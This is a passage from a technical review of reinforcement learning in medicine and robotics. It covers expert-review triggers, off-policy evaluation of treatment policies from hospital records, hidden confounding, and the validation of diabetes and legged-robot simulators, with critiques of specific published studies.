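Suppose the penalty is 100 points for hypoglycaemia and 2 points for an interruption, and a review halves the risk of hypoglycaemia. The policy should hand over whenever that risk exceeds 4%. The one-rate model gives every patient a risk of 3%, so a policy that relies on it never hands over. For the patient who exercises daily, a review would have raised the expected score by 3.5 points a day, after subtracting the interruption penalty.

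*Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes a simulated treatment system with a rule of this type. Five networks estimate the value of each treatment. The system marks a case for expert review when the standard deviation of the five estimates for any treatment exceeds about 20% of their average. Separate fixed rules check vital signs and look for forbidden drug combinations before any treatment goes ahead.

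The 20% threshold is less meaningful than it looks because the system rescales rewards to average zero, which can leave a treatment's estimated value close to zero. A value of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05 triggers a review, but a value of 10 with a standard deviation of 1.5 doesn't, even though its standard deviation is thirty times larger. The system also collects uncertain cases into batches before sending them to the expert, so the answer may come too late for the patient whose case prompted it. The rule is therefore better suited to choosing training examples than to protecting patients.

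Qin and colleagues report a low rate of expert queries at a fixed level of safety. They tested the policies in a model learned from artificially generated patients. Any factor missing from that model would also be missing from the test, so the low query rate doesn't show that the system would query an expert when one was needed.

Asking too often also causes problems. For a pump with a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, a novelty alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would interrupt the wearer about 14 times a day, sometimes while she slept, and she would probably turn it off. In a 20-bed intensive care unit with a decision every four hours for each patient, handing over one decision in ten would mean 12 reviews a day, which is manageable if someone has time set aside for them.

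A review also helps more if the reviewer has information that the policy lacks. A wearer who gets an alarm after a bicycle ride knows about the ride and can eat something. A nurse who reviews the same glucose readings remotely has no more information than the model, and may well approve the dose.

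## Testing a policy on recorded data

A hospital considering a learned policy needs to know how its patients would fare if the policy made the decisions, but it usually has only records of what clinicians did. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate the value of a policy that nobody has yet followed. The estimate can fail because too few recorded patients received the treatment the policy would have chosen, or because an unrecorded factor makes those patients differ from the rest.

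### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whom clinicians happened to treat as the policy would have. Let $\pi$ be the new policy, $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy and $G_i$ the total discounted reward in patient $i$'s record. The record's weight is

$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})},$$

and the estimated value of the policy is

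$$\hat{V}_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i.$$

The probability of a whole course of treatment is a product of decision probabilities and transition probabilities. The patient's body responds to a given dose the same way regardless of who chose it, so the transition probabilities cancel in the importance sampling ratio. Importance sampling therefore needs no transition model, and errors in such a model can't affect its estimate.

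It does need an accurate behaviour policy, which analysts usually have to estimate from the same records. In each state, clinicians must also have sometimes chosen every action the new policy might choose. The recorded state must contain everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcomes.

The infection example violates the last condition. Clinicians left half of the 2,000 patients untreated, so for a policy of never treating, each untreated patient gets a weight of 2 and each treated patient a weight of 0. With 180 deaths among the untreated patients, the estimated death rate is $2 \times 180 / 2000$, or 18%, although the true rate is 30%. If the records included severity, the 200 severe untreated patients would each get a weight of 5 and the 800 mild ones 1.25. The estimate would then be $(5 \times 100 + 1.25 \times 80)/2000$, which is the correct 30%.

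Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The estimate always lies between the lowest and highest recorded rewards, and it usually varies less from sample to sample. But it is somewhat biased when few records match the policy. For example, if only one patient matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

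### How many records count

Suppose a policy always picks the same action in a given state, and clinicians choose that action half the time. A ten-step record then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the policy throughout, and records that don't match get a weight of zero. A database of 10,000 patients would contain about ten matching records. If clinicians agreed with the policy 90% of the time, about 35% of the records would match.

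The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If ten records have equal weights and the rest have zero weight, the effective sample size is ten. Uneven weights reduce it below the number of records with nonzero weight. For example, if one record has a weight of 100 and a hundred others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is only about 4.

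*Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a policy for dosing a sedative in intensive care. The data included 2,531 admissions, but the effective sample size was 3.33.

Confidence intervals may not show how little data is left after weighting. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applied weighted importance sampling to 6,928 held-out patients and used 10,000 bootstrap samples for its interval. This is common practice, and it works well when the weight is spread across many patients. But if only one patient's recorded treatment matches the policy, every bootstrap sample that includes that patient gives the same estimate, so the interval has zero width.

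Analysts can reduce the variance by capping the weights, which is called clipping. They can also weight each reward only by the decisions that came before it, since later decisions can't have affected it. The second method doesn't help much when the reward is survival at 90 days, because every decision comes before it.

A large effective sample size does not protect against hidden confounding. In the infection example, the effective sample size is 1,000 out of 2,000, and the estimate is still wrong by 12 percentage points.

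### Predicting instead of reweighting

Fitted Q-evaluation can use records that match the policy for only part of their length. It learns a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the new policy afterwards. Starting from an initial guess, it repeats the regression

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{i,t} \Big[f(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}) - r_{i,t} - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\, Q_k(s_{i,t+1}, a')\Big]^2.$$

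Each round uses the previous round's prediction to estimate what the policy would earn from the next state onwards. The analyst then averages the final predictions over the patients' starting states and the policy's first actions. If one patient's record shows what follows a fluid bolus and another's shows what follows a vasopressor in the resulting state, the method can combine the two records.

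Joining records in this way is valid only if the state satisfies the Markov assumption. The regression must also be flexible enough to represent the policy's true value, and the records must cover the states and actions the policy would reach. Where the records don't cover them, importance sampling has few or no matching records, but the regression still produces an estimate. Frost and colleagues' study of averaged records showed that this estimate can be misleading.

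Fitted Q-evaluation is separate from the values that an algorithm learns while it trains the policy, which are subject to model exploitation.

Doubly robust estimation combines prediction with reweighting. Working backwards from the end of each record, it computes

$$\hat{V}_t = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\, \hat{Q}(s_t, a) + \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)} \Big[r_t + \gamma \hat{V}_{t+1} - \hat{Q}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

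The analyst needs only one of $\hat{Q}$ and the behaviour policy to be correct. If $\hat{Q}$ is correct, the prediction error in the bracket averages to zero whatever the weights are. If the behaviour policy is correct, the weighted errors cancel the mistakes in $\hat{Q}$.

Large weights can still produce absurd results. Suppose each of ten patients has a predicted 10% risk of death. One patient has a weight of 20 and dies, and the other nine have weights of zero. The estimated death rate is $0.1 + 20 \times 0.9 / 10$, or 190%.

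Double robustness doesn't protect against hidden confounders. In the infection records, the predicted death rate without the drug is 18% and the estimated chance of going untreated is one half. Both match the records exactly, so the prediction errors average zero and the doubly robust estimate for never treating is again 18%.

### When estimators disagree

Lee and colleagues used two estimators and got opposite rankings. These are their results for the hospital where they developed the policy, with higher values meaning less delirium:

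| Estimator | Clinicians | Learned policy | Random doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | −0.051 | 0.390 | 0.137 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.283 | −0.475 | −0.111 |

The importance sampling result for the learned policy means little because the effective sample is only about three admissions, and its 95% interval runs from −3.197 to 1.222. Fitted Q-evaluation is doubtful too, because it estimates that random doses also beat the clinicians, which is hard to believe.

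The value of the clinicians' own decisions offers a further check, because it should be close to the average reward in the records. Weighted importance sampling gave values between 0.270 and 0.292 across five subsets of the data, while fitted Q-evaluation gave values between −0.570 and 0.436. Unless the two methods averaged over different parts of the records, fitted Q-evaluation was inaccurate even for decisions that clinicians actually made. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the policy needs further off-policy evaluation.

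The same check raises doubts about a sepsis study in which the learned policy scored higher than the clinicians on all three estimators. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) reports scores of 9.18 to 8.60 with weighted importance sampling, 18.42 to 17.76 with fitted Q-evaluation and 17.80 to 17.50 with a weighted doubly robust method. However, the clinicians' value is about nine points higher with the second and third estimators than with the first. Unless the estimators use different scales, that discrepancy is far larger than the policy's advantage, which is at most 0.66.

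*EHR-MPC* (2026), which plans sepsis treatment with a learned model of the patient, argues that agreement between importance sampling and simulation is stronger evidence than either alone. This is true for errors that affect only one of the two methods. But if both depend on the same confounded records, they can agree on a wrong answer, as all the estimators do in the infection example.

### Allowing for a hidden confounder

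Instead of assuming that nothing is hidden, an analyst can ask how much a hidden factor would have to matter to change the conclusion. The marginal sensitivity model, which the earlier method for confounded records also used, puts a limit on its influence. Let $e(x)$ be the probability of treatment given the recorded variables $x$, and $e(x,u)$ the probability given the hidden factor $u$ as well. The model assumes

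$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{e(x,u)\,/\,(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)\,/\,(1-e(x))} \le \Gamma.$$

The hidden factor has no effect on treatment when $\Gamma = 1$, and can at most double or halve the odds of treatment when $\Gamma = 2$.

In the infection example, the overall odds of treatment are even, so a patient's correct weight could be anything from $1 + 1/\Gamma$ to $1 + \Gamma$. The weights in each treatment group must also add up to 2,000, because each group has to represent all the patients. The analyst finds the highest possible death rate by giving the patients who died as much weight as these rules allow, and the lowest by giving them as little as the rules allow.

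| $\Gamma$ | Death rate if everyone gets the drug | Death rate if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 31% to 46% | 15% to 23% |
| 2.06 | 27.5% to 53% | 13% to 27.5% |
| 4 | 23% to 61% | 11% to 45% |
| No limit | 18.5% to 68.5% | 9% to 59% |

The recorded ranking, in which the drug looks harmful, holds up to a $\Gamma$ of about 2.06. At a $\Gamma$ of 4, the true strength of confounding in this example, the ranges overlap so much that the two options can't be ranked from the records. Each range contains the true rate for its option, 25% with the drug and 30% without.

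Some analyses rescale the weights within each group instead of requiring them to add up to 2,000. At a $\Gamma$ of 4, this gives wider ranges for the death rate, 13% to 70% with the drug and 5% to 47% without it, and the ranking holds only up to a $\Gamma$ of 1.64. But 370 of the 2,000 patients took the drug and died, so the death rate if everyone took it would be at least 18.5%, which makes 13% impossible.

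Analysts can't determine the right value of $\Gamma$ from the records, but they can compare possible values with the effects of recorded variables. If a high lactate level triples the odds of treatment, an analyst can't easily dismiss a hidden factor that doubles them. Clinicians who know what was missing from the record can also judge whether it affected treatment more than lactate did.

The uncertainty grows quickly when decisions repeat. With even odds at each step, two patients with identical records could have weights that differ by a factor of $\Gamma$ after one decision and $\Gamma^{10}$ after ten. The factor after ten decisions is about 6 if $\Gamma$ is 1.2 and about 58 if it is 1.5. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation for Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong et al., 2020) obtains more useful bounds by assuming that the hidden factor directly affects only one decision.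 That could suit a factor that influences a single judgement on admission to hospital, but it would not suit exercise, which may affect an insulin user's dose every day.

### E-values and negative controls

An E-value summarises sensitivity to hidden confounding in a single number. If $RR$ is the ratio of the two recorded risks, with the larger on top, then

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

A hidden factor that multiplied both the probability of treatment and the risk of the outcome by $E$ could fully explain the recorded difference. A factor with a weaker link to either the treatment or the outcome would need a stronger link to the other.

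The recorded risk ratio for the infection drug is 37/18, or 2.06, so the E-value is about 3.5. Severity is four times as common among treated patients and raises the risk of death five- to ninefold. Both figures exceed 3.5, so severity could explain the entire recorded ratio. An E-value of 3.5 is therefore large only for a study that already records severity.

A negative control, which is an outcome that the suspected confounder can affect but the treatment can't, gives direct evidence of confounding. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) gives the example of an influenza vaccination study that used hospital admissions for injury as a negative control. The vaccine doesn't prevent injuries, so an apparent effect on them would suggest that vaccinated people differed from unvaccinated people in other ways.

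For the infection drug, the control could be transfer to intensive care within ten minutes of the decision, before the drug could work. Suppose this happens to 30% of severe patients and 5% of mild ones, and that the recorded rates are 25% among treated patients and 10% among untreated ones. An analyst evaluating the policy of never treating would find that it appears to prevent transfers. Since the drug could not have affected transfers that early, the analyst would know that something was missing.

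The control has to share the confounder. Ingrown toenails would show no difference between the groups, however strongly severity influenced treatment.

Analysts can also use several negative controls to shift and widen the confidence interval for the outcome they care about. Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated populations of 50,000 people. The adjusted intervals contained the true effect more often under most kinds of bias, particularly hidden confounding. However, the estimates did not consistently move closer to the true effect, so negative controls are better for detecting confounding than for correcting it.

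### A gain that depended on the reward

The choice of reward can create an apparent benefit even when the E-value is high. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied 44,894 stroke patients from 20 Korean hospitals. The policy chose among six options for preventing another stroke, such as two antiplatelet drugs or an anticoagulant with a statin. The main reward was based on the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

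Importance sampling was useless because the effective sample size was about 94 patients and the largest weight was close to a thousand trillion. Rhee therefore used fitted Q-evaluation. The training algorithm's value estimates for its own policies were 5 to 131 times larger than the fitted Q-evaluation estimates.

With a penalty for early deterioration added to the reward, the policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 ($p = 0.0002$), with an E-value of 18.37. Rhee suspected the reward mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. To test this, Rhee trained a model to predict each outcome from baseline information and subtracted the prediction from the reward.

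| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| Three-month outcome and early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| The same, with prognosis subtracted from the three-month outcome only | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 |
| The same, with prognosis subtracted from both | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| One-year outcome | 0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
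| One-year outcome with prognosis subtracted | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

With prognosis removed from both parts of the reward, the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero ($p = 0.291$). Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding and argues that E-values do not detect it, because they measure robustness to hidden causes of treatment and outcome rather than to recorded severity within the reward.

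The results show that the apparent gain was fragile, but they do not establish why. If $b(x_0)$ depends only on a patient's condition before treatment, subtracting it from the reward lowers the value of both policies by the same average amount:

$$\big(V^{\pi} - \mathbb{E}[b(x_0)]\big) - \big(V^{\pi_b} - \mathbb{E}[b(x_0)]\big) = V^{\pi} - V^{\pi_b}.$$

A correct evaluation of the same policy would therefore give the same gain before and after the subtraction. The gain changed, so either the evaluation had not properly accounted for prognosis or something else changed too. The prognosis model used 743 baseline variables and the policy's state only 421, so the subtraction may have brought in information that the evaluation lacked. The regression may also have fitted poorly. But the standard three-month reward also includes an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a near-complete recovery,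 which the corrected version lacks, and Rhee appears to have retrained the policy for each reward. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The correction can also remove real benefit. If doctors reliably give an effective drug to a recognisable group, the prognosis model will predict good outcomes for that group, and the subtraction will remove part of the drug's effect. Rhee estimates this loss at no more than 27% and describes the correction as a stress test, not as a way to measure treatment benefit.

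The E-value of 18.37 deserves less weight than its size suggests. The formula needs a risk ratio, which a difference in policy value doesn't provide, so Rhee used the exponential of the gain divided by its standard error. The result therefore depends on how precise the estimate seems. Treating all 15 cross-validation results as independent raises the E-value for the same gain to 302. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably makes the E-value too high. The $p$-values also depend on treating the 15 results as independent, although the results come from overlapping data.

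Even the original gain of 0.0101 was small. One point on the Rankin scale corresponds to about 0.167 in the reward, so the gain was roughly a sixteenth of a point. Doctors in these hospitals mostly followed the same guidelines, which left little room for improvement. In addition, 98.3% of the recorded features did not change between the policy's two decisions. A study of patients whose condition changes from hour to hour, in hospitals with more varied practice, could reach a different result. Nobody has yet repeated the analysis in another registry.

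### Checking whether the weights work

If the estimated behaviour policy is right, importance weights should give groups of patients who received different treatments similar recorded characteristics, which statisticians call covariate balance. When doctors treat mostly older patients, for example, the correct weights give the treated and untreated groups the same average age.

In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire applied this check to the sepsis problem that the AI Clinician made popular. Their version had 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses and up to 18 four-hour steps, and they estimated the behaviour policy with decision trees. On test patients, weighting improved the typical balance for only the first two steps. When they considered fluids alone, which left five possible doses, the improvement lasted for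 four steps.

This result could mean that the estimated behaviour policy is wrong, in which case evaluations that use it are likely to be biased, or that the check is too noisy to be informative about long courses of treatment. With 25 possible actions at each step, there are 15,625 possible sequences after three steps, so hardly any patients share one. Spear and colleagues found some support for the noise explanation. When they cut the training data to the size of the test set, balance failed after the same number of steps as on the test patients. Either way, the records provide no assurance that the weights are right beyond the first few decisions.

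Clipping the weights made the balance look better than it was. Over a long enough sequence, every weight reaches the cap, so all patients count equally and the weighted comparison matches the unweighted one. Dividing by the sum of the weights had a similar effect. An analyst who checks balance only after clipping or dividing can therefore conclude that the method worked when it failed.

The check can reveal that an analyst left a recorded variable out of the estimated behaviour policy, but it can't be applied to a variable that nobody recorded. Spear and colleagues therefore claim too much when they also present it as a test for hidden confounding. If the infection records included age but not severity, and the two were unrelated, the correct weights would balance age perfectly while severe patients still made up 80% of the treated group and 20% of the untreated one.

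### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to estimate that the AI Clinician would do better than doctors in the 79,073 admissions outside Boston. Rhee's review points out that they reported neither an effective sample size nor a check with fitted Q-evaluation. Patients stayed for about 14 steps on average. If doctors had chosen the policy's exact combination of doses half the time, only about five of the 79,073 records would match it at all 14 steps. The true rate of agreement could be quite different, which is why the effective sample size matters.

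Rhee also criticizes the study for relying on values from the training algorithm, but this appears to be mistaken, because Rhee's own table lists the study's method as weighted importance sampling.

*Position* (2024), by Luo, Pan and colleagues, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The performance of learned policies varied considerably with the evaluation method and the definition of states, actions and rewards. Under some combinations, random policies scored higher than learned ones. A single favourable estimate is weak evidence when other reasonable choices could have given a different answer, though the experiments don't prove that the AI Clinician's advantage came from its developers' choices.

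Confounding could also have favoured the policy. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) explains that doctors often stop vasopressors because a patient is moving to comfort care, but the records don't label the change. It cites studies in which doctors had withdrawn life support from between 0% and 84% of the patients who died in intensive care. This makes it look as if stopping the drug leads to death. The AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did, so it could be credited with avoiding deaths that the drug would not have prevented. Its developers excluded some of these patients, but Ji and colleagues showed that others remained in the data.

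In their 2019 reply, the developers cited unrecorded reasons for treatment and the model's close match with the average length of stay and mortality in the data. That match shows only that the model can reproduce the results of doctors' decisions, which is much easier than predicting the results of different decisions.

Testing on data from other hospitals was a strength of the original study because it makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned one hospital's habits. The developers of a policy for starting the drug vasopressin likewise used four sources of records, according to *OVISS*, a summary on the critical care review site The Bottom Line. But doctors everywhere respond to how ill a patient looks, so the same confounder can bias the evaluation in every hospital.

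Three of the developers also co-wrote a paper with Gottesman and others on the pitfalls of such evaluations. It is still disputed whether the estimated benefit is any guide to the real one. Many of the estimate's assumptions are doubtful, so it is a reason to study the policy further but not a forecast of lives saved.

### A checklist for recorded data

Rhee proposes six checks for clinical studies, based on the stroke analysis and not yet validated elsewhere. The list below combines these with checks suggested by the other studies, in the order a team can use them.

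1. Fix the policy, the patients, the reward and the length of a time step before looking at the results. Keep some patients, and if possible some hospitals, for the final evaluation.
2. Estimate the value of the clinicians' own decisions and compare it with the average reward in the records. If the estimator gets this wrong, don't use it for a new policy.
3. Evaluate some policies that should do badly, such as random doses. If they beat the clinicians, find out why before going further.
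4. Report the effective sample size and the largest weight. Rhee suggests not relying on importance sampling when the effective sample is below 10% of the records, though 10% of a small dataset may still be too few.
5. Check covariate balance at each step before clipping the weights, and report where it fails.
6. Use at least two estimators with different weaknesses. If they rank the policies differently, the records have not settled which is better.
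7. Repeat the evaluation with other reasonable rewards and time steps, and with baseline prognosis subtracted. Keep the policy fixed so that only the evaluation changes.
8. Run the same evaluation on a negative control outcome.
9. Report the value of $\Gamma$ at which the conclusion changes, and ask clinicians whether a hidden factor could be that strong.

The policy of never treating the infection would pass the first seven checks. Half the records match it, the estimators agree, and the estimated death rate under the clinicians' policy is exactly the recorded 27.5%. Only a well-chosen negative control or a realistic value of $\Gamma$ would give a warning, and both depend on somebody suspecting that severity matters.

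Passing all nine would still not show how the policy handles anything that changed after the records ended, such as a new drug or a different mix of patients. It would also not show how staff will respond to the policy's advice, because the clinicians in the records never received any.

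## Testing in simulators and on physical systems

Simulators and physical tests let a team see what happens when a policy does something that isn't in the recorded data. But if the team tests the policy in the simulator that trained it, the test leaves out the same real-world factors that the training did. The team therefore needs to test it in a simulator with different errors and, eventually, on the real machine.

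### Changing the equations

Many tests only vary the parameters of one model. For example, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tests an insulin controller on 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual children from a single simulator, which uses the same equations for every patient. Such a test can show that a policy fits one patient too closely, as the 2026 study of unseen diabetes patients did, but not that a policy fails because the equations omit exercise. Domain randomisation during training has the same limit.

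A structural test changes the simulator's equations. The team freezes the policy and adds one omitted mechanism at a time, keeping the virtual patients, meals and random numbers the same so that any change in the results comes from the new mechanism. The invented figures below show how a team might report the losses for an insulin policy.

| Simulator | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
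| Training simulator | 78% | 1.0% |
| With insulin sensitivity that changes from day to day | 74% | 1.6% |
| With sensor faults | 76% | 1.4% |
| With exercise | 75% | 3.0% |
| With all three mechanisms | 68% | 6.5% |
| A different simulator that includes all three | 64% | 8.0% |

Added separately, the three mechanisms raise the time below 70 mg/dL by 0.6, 0.4 and 2.0 percentage points. If their effects were additive, the time below 70 mg/dL would be 4.0% with all three present, but it is 6.5%. The policy handles a sensor fault on a quiet evening but performs much worse when the fault follows a bicycle ride.

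The last row comes from a different model family, a simulator with its own equations for how the body handles glucose and insulin. The team should keep this family out of training and tuning, because it stops being an independent test once developers have adjusted the policy to do well in it.

In *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, the researchers designed a controller with one model and tested it in a simulator built on another, which includes exercise. The test covered 99 virtual patients over two days, with several meals and one period of activity. Because the parameters of one model had no direct equivalent in the other, the researchers first had to fit their own model to each virtual patient. They appear to have fitted it to the test scenario itself, which would make the test easier than treating a new patient.

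Simulators with different equations can still leave out the same factor. The exercise simulator in that test drew on data from 20 people, and its builders also checked it against virtual copies of those 20, so it may misrepresent anyone who responds to exercise differently. In *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity*, Deichmann, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) note that the effects of exercise depend strongly on its duration and intensity and vary greatly between patients. A team with several simulators should list the mechanisms in each, because a factor missing from all of them remains untested.

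### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the widely used UVA/Padova simulator to test algorithms for automated insulin delivery, and its history shows how a simulator's omissions come to light. It divides the body into compartments, or pools in which a substance mixes evenly. Glucose moves between a pool for the blood and fast-exchanging tissues and another for slower tissues. Insulin passes from under the skin into the blood and liver, and food passes through the stomach and gut. The simulator also imitates glucose sensor errors and the way pumps deliver insulin.

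*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of such algorithms. According to the University of Virginia, this let its researchers begin tests in people based on simulation alone and cut development time from several years to six months.

The UVA/PADOVA simulator came with 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. In *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain that reliable data on how the parameters vary together existed only for adults without diabetes. The builders kept that pattern of variation and changed the averages, assuming, for example, that children are more sensitive to insulin than adults and adolescents are less sensitive.

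Trials in people then exposed a more serious problem. Patients using automated insulin delivery had hypoglycaemia much more often than the virtual patients did, according to Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014), in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*. Part of the cause was the form of an equation. When glucose falls low enough, insulin becomes more effective at removing it from the blood, which pushes it lower still. The 2013 version of the simulator represents this with an extra term:

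$$U = \frac{\big[V_{m0} + V_{mx}\,X\,(1 + r_1 \cdot \text{risk})\big]\,G_t}{K_{m0} + G_t}.$$

$U$ is the rate at which tissues take up glucose under the influence of insulin, $X$ is the strength of insulin's action and $G_t$ is the glucose in the tissues. The other symbols are parameters. The risk term is zero at normal glucose, grows as glucose falls to 60 mg/dL and stays constant below that. The 2008 version had no risk term, and raising $V_{mx}$ to compensate would have made insulin too strong at normal glucose. Varying the 2008 model's parameters across thousands of virtual patients would therefore not have revealed the error.

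The 2013 version also added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose. Visentin and colleagues compared this version with 96 glucose profiles from 24 patients, recorded after dinners and breakfasts, and found that it reproduced the frequency of hypoglycaemia well. However, each profile covered only one meal, and the same researchers had built the simulator.

| Version | What it added | What it still lacked |
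|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Meals, insulin, sensors and pumps | Stronger insulin action at low glucose; glucagon |
| 2013 | Stronger insulin action at low glucose; glucagon | Changes over the course of a day |
| 2018 | Insulin sensitivity that varies over the day; the early-morning rise in glucose; a new model of sensor error | Exercise |

The FDA accepted the first two versions of the UVA/Padova simulator only for a single meal. The review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that their parameters stay constant, so the same meal gives the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Dalla Man and colleagues warned that results for several meals would not be realistic. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues extended the valid range to one day in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018). That version still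 did not include exercise, according to the study that tested its controller in a different simulator.

Developers of learned policies often cite the FDA's acceptance of the simulator as evidence that their tests are realistic. The strength of that evidence depends on which version they used and how many days they simulated. A safe result over a week in the 2008 version is weak evidence of safety, because that version understates hypoglycaemia and nobody validated the simulator over that length of time. Poor results are more informative. The review *Diabetes Technology* recommends simulation for ruling out bad algorithms and testing extreme situations, but says that good simulated performance doesn't guarantee good performance in people.

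### Credibility for a stated use

Regulators now assess whether there is enough evidence to trust a simulator for one stated purpose, rather than whether it is good in general. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) takes this approach, and Pathmanathan (2024), who works at the agency, set out its nine steps in a webinar of the same title.

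The manufacturer begins with a specific question about the real world. For an insulin controller, it might ask whether adults' blood glucose stays above 54 mg/dL for six hours after an unannounced meal of up to 100 g of carbohydrate. The manufacturer then states the context of use, which is what the simulator will calculate and what other evidence will help answer the question. Next it assesses the model risk, the possibility that a wrong result leads to a decision that harms someone. The risk is high if the simulation replaces a trial in people and an error could cause a seizure.

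Before running the study, the manufacturer chooses the evidence it will collect, sets a target for the quality of that evidence and explains why it should be enough. The evidence might include checks of the computer code, laboratory tests and comparisons with patients. The targets rise with the risk. In Pathmanathan's example, the target for a laboratory comparison ranges from one sample, to several, to a statistically meaningful number. The manufacturer then collects the evidence, judges whether it is adequate and writes a report that includes the limitations.

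The 2023 guidance covers models, and parts of hybrid models, that are built from physical or biological principles, but not models learned entirely from data. In January 2025 the FDA issued a similar seven-step draft for AI models used in submissions for drugs and biological products (summarised in Orrick's *FDA Proposes Draft Guidance on Assessing the Credibility of AI Models*, 2025). The draft measures model risk by how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be (Clinical Leader, 2025). Neither guidance document covers a purely learned simulator offered as evidence for a medical device, although a team could follow the same steps.

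For a learned policy, the context of use has to specify the policy, because evidence gathered with one policy doesn't necessarily apply to another.

### The ANYmal D audit

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) tested how far a simulator's accuracy on recordings extends beyond them. The simulator was the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts the next state of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. A policy can learn to walk using the network's predictions, in stretches of 100 time steps, or two seconds of motion.

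Singh rebuilt the network and trained it on the one recording its developers had released, which has 10,000 rows and lasts 200 seconds. The rebuilt simulators predicted held-out parts of the recording accurately. Singh then trained policies inside three of them and ran each policy for 80 episodes in a separate physics model of the robot. All three fell in every episode, which is another case of model exploitation. A policy trained in the developers' released network fell in 10% of episodes, even though it had earned a lower reward during training than the other three.

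None of the 10,000 rows contains a fall. In the rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2% of the failing policies' episodes ended in a fall, so the policies had little reason to avoid falling. They had also moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the developers' policy did.

The missing falls are a plausible explanation but probably not a complete one. Singh generated 6 million more transitions in the physics model, some from failed policies and random motion, so they almost certainly included many falls. Policies trained in a simulator built from these data still didn't walk. Singh traced part of that failure to design mistakes, including a training run too short to cover more than about a tenth of the data.

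The problem with prediction error is especially clear in the longer of the two training runs on these data. The errors in the table below are averages over 45 measurements of the robot's state, each scaled by its normal variation. The last column shows how often the developers' policy, which walks well in the physics model, fell when Singh ran it in each simulator.

| Simulator | Error after 1 step | After 8 | After 100 | After 368 | Falls by a policy known to walk |
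|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released network | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% |
| Trained longer on 6 million transitions | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% |

The new simulator predicts better at every length up to 100 steps, the span a policy trains on, but a good policy can't walk in it. Singh found the same mismatch after slightly adjusting the released network. All 18 adjusted copies predicted better one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk.

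The reason lies in where the error is measured. If $e(s,a)$ is the simulator's error for a given state and action, and $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends there, the error that matters for a new policy is

$$\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\, e(s,a).$$

A recording made under an old policy $\pi_b$ gives the average error weighted by $d^{\pi_b}$, not by the new policy's distribution. Suppose the error is 1 in normal walking and 50 when the robot is about to fall. If the old policy never comes close to falling, the measured error is 1. For a new policy that spends a fifth of its time close to falling, the average error is 10.8. Testing on a held-out part of the old recording doesn't help, because that part has the same weights.

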